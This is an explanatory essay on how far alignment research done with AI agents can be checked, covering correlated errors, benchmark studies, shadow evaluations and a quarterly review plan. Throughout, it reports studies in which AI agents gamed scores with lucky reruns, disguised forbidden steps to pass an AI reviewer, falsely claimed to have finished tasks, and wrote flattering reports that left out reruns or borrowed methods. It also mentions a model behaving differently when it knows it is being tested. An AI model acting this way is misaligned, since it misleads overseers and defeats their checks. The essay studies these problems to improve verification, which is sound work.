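Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests on impossible or unfinished tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing its task in 29% of samples. These results show that models sometimes fake success, but the testers caught these cases, so the figures do not measure how often reviewers miss such behaviour.

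Honest mistakes may be a harder problem than deliberate corner-cutting. Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, points out that people notice when an AI cuts corners because it does so on easy tasks too. If developers fix that, they may be left with an AI that tries hard but is not good enough at the hardest alignment problems. Its mistaken solutions would look right both to people and to the AI itself.

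**Unfamiliar mistakes.** Reviewers learn what to look for from the mistakes that people make, and an AI may make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test could see the name and behave well because of it, which would invalidate the test. A human researcher probably wouldn't choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to check it. The example is hypothetical, and there is little direct evidence on how often such mistakes occur or how often reviewers miss them. Such mistakes should also become easier to catch once reviewers have seen a few.

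**Correlated outputs.** Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Human scientists also have shared biases, but rival groups use different methods and are keen to find each other's mistakes. The evidence that AI errors overlap is fairly strong, but Kohli's nine AI judges answered short questions about language, so the overlap could be larger or smaller in research.

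Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, had raised this problem in reply to Leike's essay. Leike agreed it was a concern but expected people to keep checking the important results for some time, and to change the AI's instructions when they found a shared error. This should work for errors that people find, but not for those that both the AI and its reviewers overlook.

**Volume.** Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, so reviewers may hurry. A safety assessment that cites hundreds of results also has many more hidden connections between those results than one that cites ten. The evidence comes from outside alignment research. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, human review fell behind as the number of code changes grew. A research group could avoid this by publishing less, but it would lose some of the speed it adopted the agents to gain.

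Aligning a system far more capable than people may require arguments built on concepts that no human reviewer understands, though this is conjecture about future research. Leike wrote in January that researchers could still read and understand what their models produced, and he expects them to understand the work of an AI that is about as good at alignment research as they are. Pfau worries that an AI that does many papers' worth of work in a week may develop intuitions about which ideas are promising that it cannot explain. Its supervisors would then have to follow hunches they could not assess, or give up some of the AI's speed.

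Computers can check some arguments that people cannot follow, if someone writes them as formal proofs. A checked proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but people still have to judge whether those assumptions hold for a real AI system.

### Ten papers with one shared flaw

Correlated outputs can make a safety assessment badly wrong even if every paper it relies on reports its results accurately. Suppose ten papers each test whether a new model is safe. Each has a 0.9 probability of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 0.3 probability if it is not, and all ten results are favourable.

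A favourable result is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the papers are independent, these factors multiply, so ten favourable results are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely from a safe model. Someone who began with even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a flaw which makes each one come out favourable at the 0.9 rate whether or not the model is safe. They might all rely on the same theory of how models behave, for instance, and the theory might be wrong. The probabilities of ten favourable results are then

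if the model is safe: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

if it is unsafe: 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0349

The papers are evidence for safety by a factor of only about 10 to 1. If safe and unsafe were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the model is unsafe is now 1 in 11, or about 9%.

| Favourable papers | Odds in favour of safety if the papers are independent | Odds with a 10% chance of the shared flaw |
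|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

For n favourable papers and a probability q of the shared flaw, the odds are

odds = 1 ÷ [q + (1 − q) ÷ 3ⁿ]

The odds can never exceed 1 ÷ q, where q is the chance of the flaw, however many papers there are. An eleventh paper of the same kind would add almost nothing. A paper that could not have the flaw would triple the odds to 30 to 1, and research that halved the chance of the flaw would double them to 20 to 1. An organisation with a thousand AI agents could easily have them write more papers of the same kind instead.

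The 10% is only for illustration, and in practice nobody knows the figure. The connections between papers can also be harder to see than a single shared assumption. When two fair coins are tossed, knowing one of three facts (the first result, the second result and whether they match) doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third. Papers can depend on each other in the same way, and checking them in pairs would not reveal it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced bundles of mortgages using correlations from years in which house prices had only risen, and their models failed together when prices fell.

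Safety engineers sometimes draw diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to show which evidence depends on which assumptions. These help with connections that somebody has thought of. An AI could also pick out a few key papers for people to study closely, but the assessment would then depend on whether the AI picked the right ones.

### Carlsmith's more hopeful analysis

In a 2025 essay that Bowkis and colleagues draw on, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it. They can check some work by seeing whether a number goes up or down, such as a model's score on a test for flattery. In what he calls normal science, researchers have to interpret experiments, but they can test each interpretation with more experiments. In conceptual research, they can check claims only by thinking and arguing. He puts much of philosophy and forecasting in this last category, along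 with some alignment work, such as identifying new threats and judging overall strategies.

Carlsmith thinks that much of alignment research is normal science and that people have a good record of evaluating such work. He worries most about conceptual research, where disagreements can last for generations. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for checking the rest. For example, agents could run thousands of experiments on whether AI debates help people find the truth, or on how models trained on easy problems behave on hard ones.

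Carlsmith's goal is also more modest than aligning a superintelligence directly. He wants AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, and people should find its work easier to judge than a superintelligence's. Its research may still be harder to judge than a human colleague's. Carlsmith notes that people usually have reason to believe a colleague is trying to get the right answer, and may lack such evidence about an AI. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing human work is good.

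He is somewhat reassured that companies need to solve similar problems to automate biology or AI development, and will spend heavily to solve them. But the solutions might come too late for alignment, and a method reliable enough for product design may not be reliable enough for deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system.

One critic replied that normal science depends more on conceptual judgement than Carlsmith allows. The critic had found two very different figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers in the brain. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures. One experiment probably measured something else, the time the chemical takes to clear the gap between the cells. Carlsmith answered that once somebody suggests this explanation, others can test it. The critic replied that researchers can check an AI's report that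 something is missing from a paper, but have no comparable way to check its report that nothing is missing.

This is probably the more serious difficulty in practice, because a safety assessment depends on the absence of undiscovered problems.

Training an AI on easy problems and testing it on harder ones may also fail to reveal errors. If people can grade both of these sets but not the hardest problems, good test results may mean that the AI has learned to do good research, or that it has learned what people think good research looks like. The difference would appear only on the hardest problems, where nobody could detect it.

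### Objections to Bowkis and colleagues

A common objection is that researchers know AI-written work can be poor and will give it less weight than their own. They may end up with a million AI-written papers that are worth no more to them than a few thousand good human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort, and researchers would have much less false confidence than Bowkis and colleagues fear.

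This is plausible for any single paper, but it only partly addresses the problem of correlated evidence. Suppose a sceptical reader of the ten papers multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each favourable result, instead of by 3. If she still assumes that the papers are independent, she arrives at 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, when the right answer is 10 to 1. A factor of about 1.26 per paper would give her the right answer for ten papers, but for a hundred papers it would give her ten billion to 1, when the right answer would still be 10 to 1. To avoid overconfidence, she has to discount the collection as a whole, and for that she needs some idea of what the papers have in common.

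Other critics say that the hard-to-supervise part of the work is smaller than the paper suggests. Engineers who test self-driving cars and other machines measure how many of the relevant situations their tests cover, and have methods for finding situations they missed. One engineer suggested that alignment researchers could do the same, but accepted that this would not show whether a test is relevant to alignment or how to combine correlated results.

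Some alignment work has objective tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that train models to correct one known failure at a time, such as deception or complying with prompts designed to get around safety rules. The agents improved scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the models' general ability. Corrections are tested on benchmarks chosen in advance, so a persuasive report cannot change the result. But a benchmark for deception is a proxy, and people have to judge how well a better score predicts behaviour elsewhere.

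AI can also find errors, including its own. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically answered right away that it had not. A separate AI reviewer gave him a reasonable picture of fairly simple work. On harder work, reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for, and sometimes they missed it even then. Work that involved cheating could also get better reviews than work that had made more progress.

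Research done without AI also contains undetected errors. Psychologists, for example, have failed to reproduce many findings that their field published without AI assistance. The relevant comparison is between the errors that survive review in AI-assisted alignment research and those that would have survived in the same research without AI. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more errors to survive with AI, but they do not measure the difference. AI-assisted research could turn out more reliable if AI reviewers catch enough of the mistakes that people make.

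Geoffrey Irving and Pfau, two of the four people who wrote the paper, are now among the founders of Resolution, a nonprofit announced in June 2026 that plans to automate alignment research on a large scale. It intends to combine mathematical theory with experiments, because a wrong idea that passes one kind of test may fail the other. It also plans to have models check their work against a model from a different family, although models from different families make some of the same errors. Resolution is not confident that automation will succeed in time, but its founders evidently regard the problems in the paper as work to be done rather than a reason to give up on automated research.

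### What carries over from other professions

Many alignment researchers spend much of their time programming, and there is no obvious reason they would judge AI's effect on their speed better than the developers in METR's first trial did. The perception gap therefore probably carries over to them. The slowdown in that trial does not, because the developers were using much older tools.

The consultants' experiment more closely resembles interpreting results. An alignment researcher who asks an AI to explain an ambiguous experiment could end up with a well-written report and the wrong conclusion, as many of the consultants did with their misleading spreadsheet. But the consultants had no particular reason to expect a trap, while alignment researchers study how AI goes wrong. This may protect them somewhat, as scepticism did in *Bias in the Loop*.

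The evidence from doctors is the weakest guide, because researchers still disagree about whether AI reduced skill in colonoscopy, and looking for growths on a screen has little in common with designing an experiment. Reading transcripts is more like colonoscopy, since researchers search through mostly ordinary behaviour for rare signs of trouble. If Claude does most of that reading, new researchers may never learn to recognise those signs themselves. Shen and Tamkin's trial, in which programmers learned less about finding errors when an assistant wrote their code, is better evidence for this concern than the studies of doctors.

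The consultants' task had a right answer, METR had recorded times, and the colonoscopy researchers could count the growths that doctors found. But nobody has the answer in advance for the most important judgements in alignment, such as whether good behaviour in tests will continue in a more capable system. Studies of other professions can therefore suggest which mistakes alignment researchers are likely to overlook, but they cannot show how often researchers miss mistakes in those judgements.

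## How to check the quality of AI-assisted alignment research

Alignment researchers have no answer key for their hardest judgements, but they can test AI on related work that they can check. A computer can score some results. People have already solved some of the problems, so evaluators know how much improvement was possible. For open-ended questions, evaluators may have only the opinions of experts who have worked on them. In recent tests, AI did well when it could keep improving a score, and poorly when it had to invent a method or decide what would count as a good answer.

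### Benchmarks that the AI never sees

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or situations with a rule for scoring the answers. If an AI tries a hundred ways of training a model and keeps the one with the best score, some of that score will come from luck or from quirks of the benchmark. Researchers therefore use a held-out benchmark, which the AI does not see while it works.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, AI agents worked on ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train a small model out of it. They read earlier research, wrote a training program, ran it for about half an hour and got a score. They also saw each other's results, so one agent could improve on another's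 method.

A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved. If a model answers honestly on 40% of a benchmark's questions before training and 70% afterwards, the method scores (70 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or 50%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which is low for a method that works on only some benchmarks. A method that scores 80%, 80% and 1% on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 54% but a geometric mean of 19%. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

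On the held-out benchmark, the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose which leading methods to examine further, so those scores were no longer an independent test of the chosen methods. They tested these methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI talks to the model and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison, including on models up to 4.7 times as large.

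This is good evidence that agents can correct failures that people already know how to measure. But the benchmark results did not always match Petri's. In an extra run on flattery, the agents could test only ideas that another model had judged surprising. Their best method scored higher on the benchmark than the best method from the ordinary run, but it did worse under Petri and left the model barely less prone to flattery than before training. Anyone who had only the benchmark scores would have chosen the wrong method.

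Scoring agents against one benchmark at a time worked much worse. One team of agents working on hidden instructions closed 71% of the gap on its benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, its method closed 2% of the gap on one and −12% on the other, meaning the model got worse. Three more teams each used a different benchmark to try to make a model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety rules). All three raised their own scores, but almost none of the gain carried over to the other benchmarks. The researchers also had to filter out some methods that scored well by making the model refuse harmless requests too.

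A research group that copies this design should therefore use several benchmarks that measure the failure in different ways, and set aside at least one test until it has chosen a method. Someone should also check the benchmarks for errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, are broken. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the Anthropic study, says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version drops that phrase, which is sensible because people choose the benchmarks and can choose badly.

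### The comparison with 28 human researchers

In the Anthropic study, 28 people with experience in AI safety were also asked to propose training methods. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of work on average.

The people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could run a method, see which benchmark it failed on and fix it. Under the geometric mean, a method scores zero if it fails to improve just one benchmark, however well it does on the others, and a first draft can easily do that. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. A fairer comparison would give people the same chance to revise, or score only the agents' first attempts.

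The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose all 150 methods would close 20% of the gap, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will average about 33%. There were roughly four human ideas per failure, and the highest of four such scores will average about 25%. The AI would seem to win by 8 points even though every idea was equally good. The researchers acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. To remove the bias from picking the highest score, they could retrain the winning method several times and score it on new questions.

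Some agents tried to exploit the same kind of luck. An AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, and the researchers excluded 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved disguising a forbidden step so that the AI reviewer would approve it (some attempts fell into more than one category). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and that was a lucky re-run.

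The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor recognised. If it catches half of all cases, the true share is nearly 5%. The agents ran on the same model that confirmed the cheating, so that model may share their blind spots. Adding known cases of cheating to the records would help estimate how many the monitor misses.

### Answers that people know and the AI does not

Benchmark scores measure how much an AI has improved something, but not how much improvement was possible. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test that measures the second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, chose a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The group then asked two models that had never seen the technique to invent something as good. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

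GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous estimate. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from reruns that went against the spirit of the task. After adjusting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' reports made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance, and both had recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The reports also described the new methods at length without making clear that they did little or that other people had invented them. Few of the statements were false, so a reviewer who checked each sentence could still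 have been misled. The full list of runs would have been more informative.

Epoch AI could detect all this because it had the logs and knew what a real success looked like. Its evaluators still had to check every result by hand, which took time the AI was supposed to save.

A test like this stops being valid once new models have read the answer. GPT-6 Astra, which came out before Epoch AI finished its report, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. It never mentioned the method in its account, although it had searched the code for the method's name. It still did not match the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when the evaluators gave it the paper, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

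An alignment group could build a similar test from its own unpublished results. It might give an AI the records from an old experiment in which the group eventually found a hidden flaw, and see whether the AI finds the flaw. The group can't learn much from one case about how often an AI will succeed, and flaws that people have found may be easier to find than those they have missed.

### Grading by the authors of an unpublished paper

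Many research questions have no score to improve. In a shadow evaluation, an AI works on the question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran two shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to tell when a model that makes predictions from tables is working on data unlike its training data.

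For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, computing time for experiments and full internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, including reading the literature, repairing faults on rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but they rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

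Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five failures. The agents had poor judgement about what counts as publishable evidence, and dropped good ideas after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data. When reviewers criticised the design of an experiment, the agents added caveats to the paper instead of designing a better experiment. They made small corrections but never abandoned a failing approach to start again. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. Over several days they lost track of their instructions, so both papers exceeded the page limit.

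The agent working on tables tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called this "a huge leap". The same mistake could be dangerous in alignment research, where an agent might try six ways to make a model misbehave, see nothing wrong, and report that the model is safe. A search for faked data would not find this error, because every experiment would be real.

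Earlier research agents often failed more crudely. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues) found that agents invented experimental results and described methods they never carried out. In the shadow evaluations, helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

The agents could also ask other AIs to review their drafts. These reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human authors later made, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents' own reviewer usually rated the papers a "weak reject", a milder verdict than the human authors gave. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Because both papers were bad, the experiment cannot show whether AI reviewers recognise good work or would reject almost anything. Including a strong paper by a human would help to answer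 this.

Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators for forecasts. The median respondent gave a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, but the agents solved all but one of their technical problems. Seven of eleven expected the agents to select favourable results, but the logs showed no significant sign of it. These respondents were AI researchers, and they misjudged where the work would go wrong. If reviewers do the same, they will spend their time checking the wrong parts.

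The study used only two questions, although a repeat of one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own solutions. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have influenced how they interpreted the logs. No person tried the same questions in six days, so the study does not show that a human would have done better in that time. A group repeating the study could ask an outside researcher to try this, put both papers into the same format, and give them to the graders without saying which one the AI wrote.

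Original authors are still better graders than conference reviewers for this purpose. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Someone who submits many AI-written papers to a conference can also report only the acceptances.

Newer models will probably get better grades. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects, when judged by the standards for human staff. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) consider such abilities increasingly hard to measure. The scores above describe models from mid-2026, so a team should repeat the tests whenever it changes its tools.

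### What the tests leave open about people working with AI

In all of these tests, AI did the research alone. A person supervising the agents might have made up for their weaknesses by insisting on better data or telling them to start again, but might also have accepted a fluent paper full of careful caveats. The graders in the shadow evaluations had spent months on their question before they saw the AI's answer, whereas a team that gives an AI a new question has nobody who has already studied it in that depth.

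Part of the Anthropic study combined human and AI work. Thirty runs started from a human researcher's idea, and 30 from whatever the agents chose. The results were about equally good. But the researchers only supplied the starting ideas and did not interpret results or decide when to stop, so we can learn little from this about the value of human supervision. The work also had clear scores, while Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about work without them.

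None of these studies compares researchers' opinion of their AI-assisted work with an independent check of the same work. METR's first trial made that comparison for programmers' speed. For the quality of alignment research, it would mean asking researchers how likely their conclusions are to be right, then having someone else check those conclusions.

The need for such checks is probably growing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. These are self-reports, and the hours saved may be as unreliable as programmers' estimates were. But the backlog and the demand for verification make sense, since producing an idea has become much easier and testing it often has not. Google DeepMind's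 *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

Chat records show roughly how often users check answers within a chat. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the work needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, and their follow-up questions may have missed errors.

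### A quarterly plan for a research team

Suppose an alignment team produces 120 AI-assisted analyses a quarter. The team might use one to test whether a new training method made a model more honest, and another to check whether a batch of transcripts contains attempts to deceive users. Before the quarter starts, the team defines a serious error as one that would reverse a conclusion or change a decision based on it.

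| Check | Number per quarter | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers record what they expect to find, and later how sure they are of the conclusion | All 120 | Confidence calibration |
| A second analyst repeats a random sample independently | 30 | The rate of serious errors |
| A colleague plants known errors in material for review | 20 | The miss rate |
| Researchers answer some randomly chosen questions without AI | 12 extra | A baseline for time and errors |
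| Somebody compares the conclusions with later evidence after six and twelve months | All 120 | Errors that take time to appear |

**Predictions.** Before each analysis, the researcher writes down the expected result and what evidence would change their mind. This makes it harder to accept whatever explanation the AI later gives for the data. Afterwards, the researcher estimates the probability that a second analyst will reach the same conclusion. If these estimates average 95%, the team should expect one or two disagreements in 30 checks. Six or more would be strong evidence of overconfidence, because accurate estimates would produce that many in only about one of every 300 sets of 30 checks.

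**Independent re-analysis.** The team draws the 30 analyses to check after all the analyses are finished, so that nobody can take extra care with those 30. The second analyst gets the question and the raw data, but not the first analyst's code, conclusion or conversation with the AI. They work without AI if possible. A model from another company is a weaker substitute. If the two conclusions differ, a third person decides which is right without knowing who wrote which.

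Re-analysis will not reveal a flaw in how the data were collected, so for perhaps five of the 30, the second analyst should repeat the experiment from the beginning. At two days each, the 30 re-analyses take 60 working days, or nearly all of one person's quarter, and the repeated experiments add to this. The team should also check every analysis that supports a major safety decision, but keep those results separate because those analyses are not a random sample.

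**Seeded errors.** The planted mistakes should resemble ones that AI has made in real research, such as training data copied from a test, the best of ten runs reported as the only run, or a claim that a model never lies based on six conversations. The team should plant some in finished reports to test ordinary reviewers, and others in copies of the raw data to test the second analysts. Twenty planted errors will give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, but if the team catches 48 of 80 over a year, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 70%. This estimate combines reviewers and analysts, so the team should also look at each group separately.

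The team randomly selects 12 additional questions for researchers to answer without AI, and second analysts check all 12 analyses. This gives the team some idea of how many errors it would make without AI and keeps researchers in practice. The sample is too small to detect a modest difference. After a year, with 48 unassisted and 120 assisted analyses checked, the team would have a good chance of noticing a rise in serious errors from 5% to nearly 20%, but not from 5% to 8%.

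**Follow-up.** Six and twelve months after each analysis, someone who did not work on it looks for evidence against it, such as a later experiment that contradicts it or a model that behaved differently in use than predicted. The check is easier if the original conclusion included a number, such as a prediction that the model will mislead users in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

### What zero errors in 30 checks means

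The team may well find no serious errors in its first 30 checks. If each analysis has a probability p of containing one, and the second analysts catch every error, the chance of 30 clean checks is (1 − p)³⁰. At an error rate of 5%, this happens 21% of the time. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, the team sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

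A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of clean checks, which gives 10% here. At that rate the team would produce about 12 seriously wrong analyses a quarter, and every check could still come back clean.

| Clean checks in a row | Highest plausible error rate if checkers catch everything | If checkers catch 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 16% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 8% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 4% |
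| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

A team needs about 300 checks that find no errors to bring the upper limit on its error rate down to 1%, or about 500 if checkers catch only 60% of errors. At 30 checks a quarter, 300 would take two and a half years. By then the team would have changed its AI tools several times, and most of the checks would be of work done with tools it no longer used. A team that needs to rule out an error rate above 1% has to check far more of its work each quarter, or find some other reason to trust it.

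These limits hold only if errors occur independently. If all 120 analyses used the same faulty script, they could all be wrong, and a rate estimated from earlier quarters would not reveal the problem. The random draw supports a narrower conclusion even if errors are not independent. If checkers catch every error and find none in 30 analyses drawn at random from this quarter's 120, then probably no more than nine of the 120 contain errors.

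Finding one serious error raises the highest plausible error rate from 9.5% to about 15%. The team should then look for the cause and check every other analysis that used the same script, data or instructions. This search may find more errors than another 30 random checks would.

### Errors the plan cannot find

The plan will miss a mistake that both analysts make. If everyone in the field believes that a certain pattern inside a model indicates honesty, a second analyst will probably interpret the pattern the same way, and so will the person who settles disagreements. Nobody will plant this kind of error either.

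It will also miss errors in how the team combines its results, such as overlooking an assumption that many of the analyses share. To test for this, the team could give two groups the same set of analyses and ask each for its own overall safety assessment. If the groups disagree, at least one is wrong, but they could also agree because both overlooked the same assumption.

Some analyses may hold for the model the team tested but not for its successor. Follow-up can reveal this only after the successor is in use, which may be too late.
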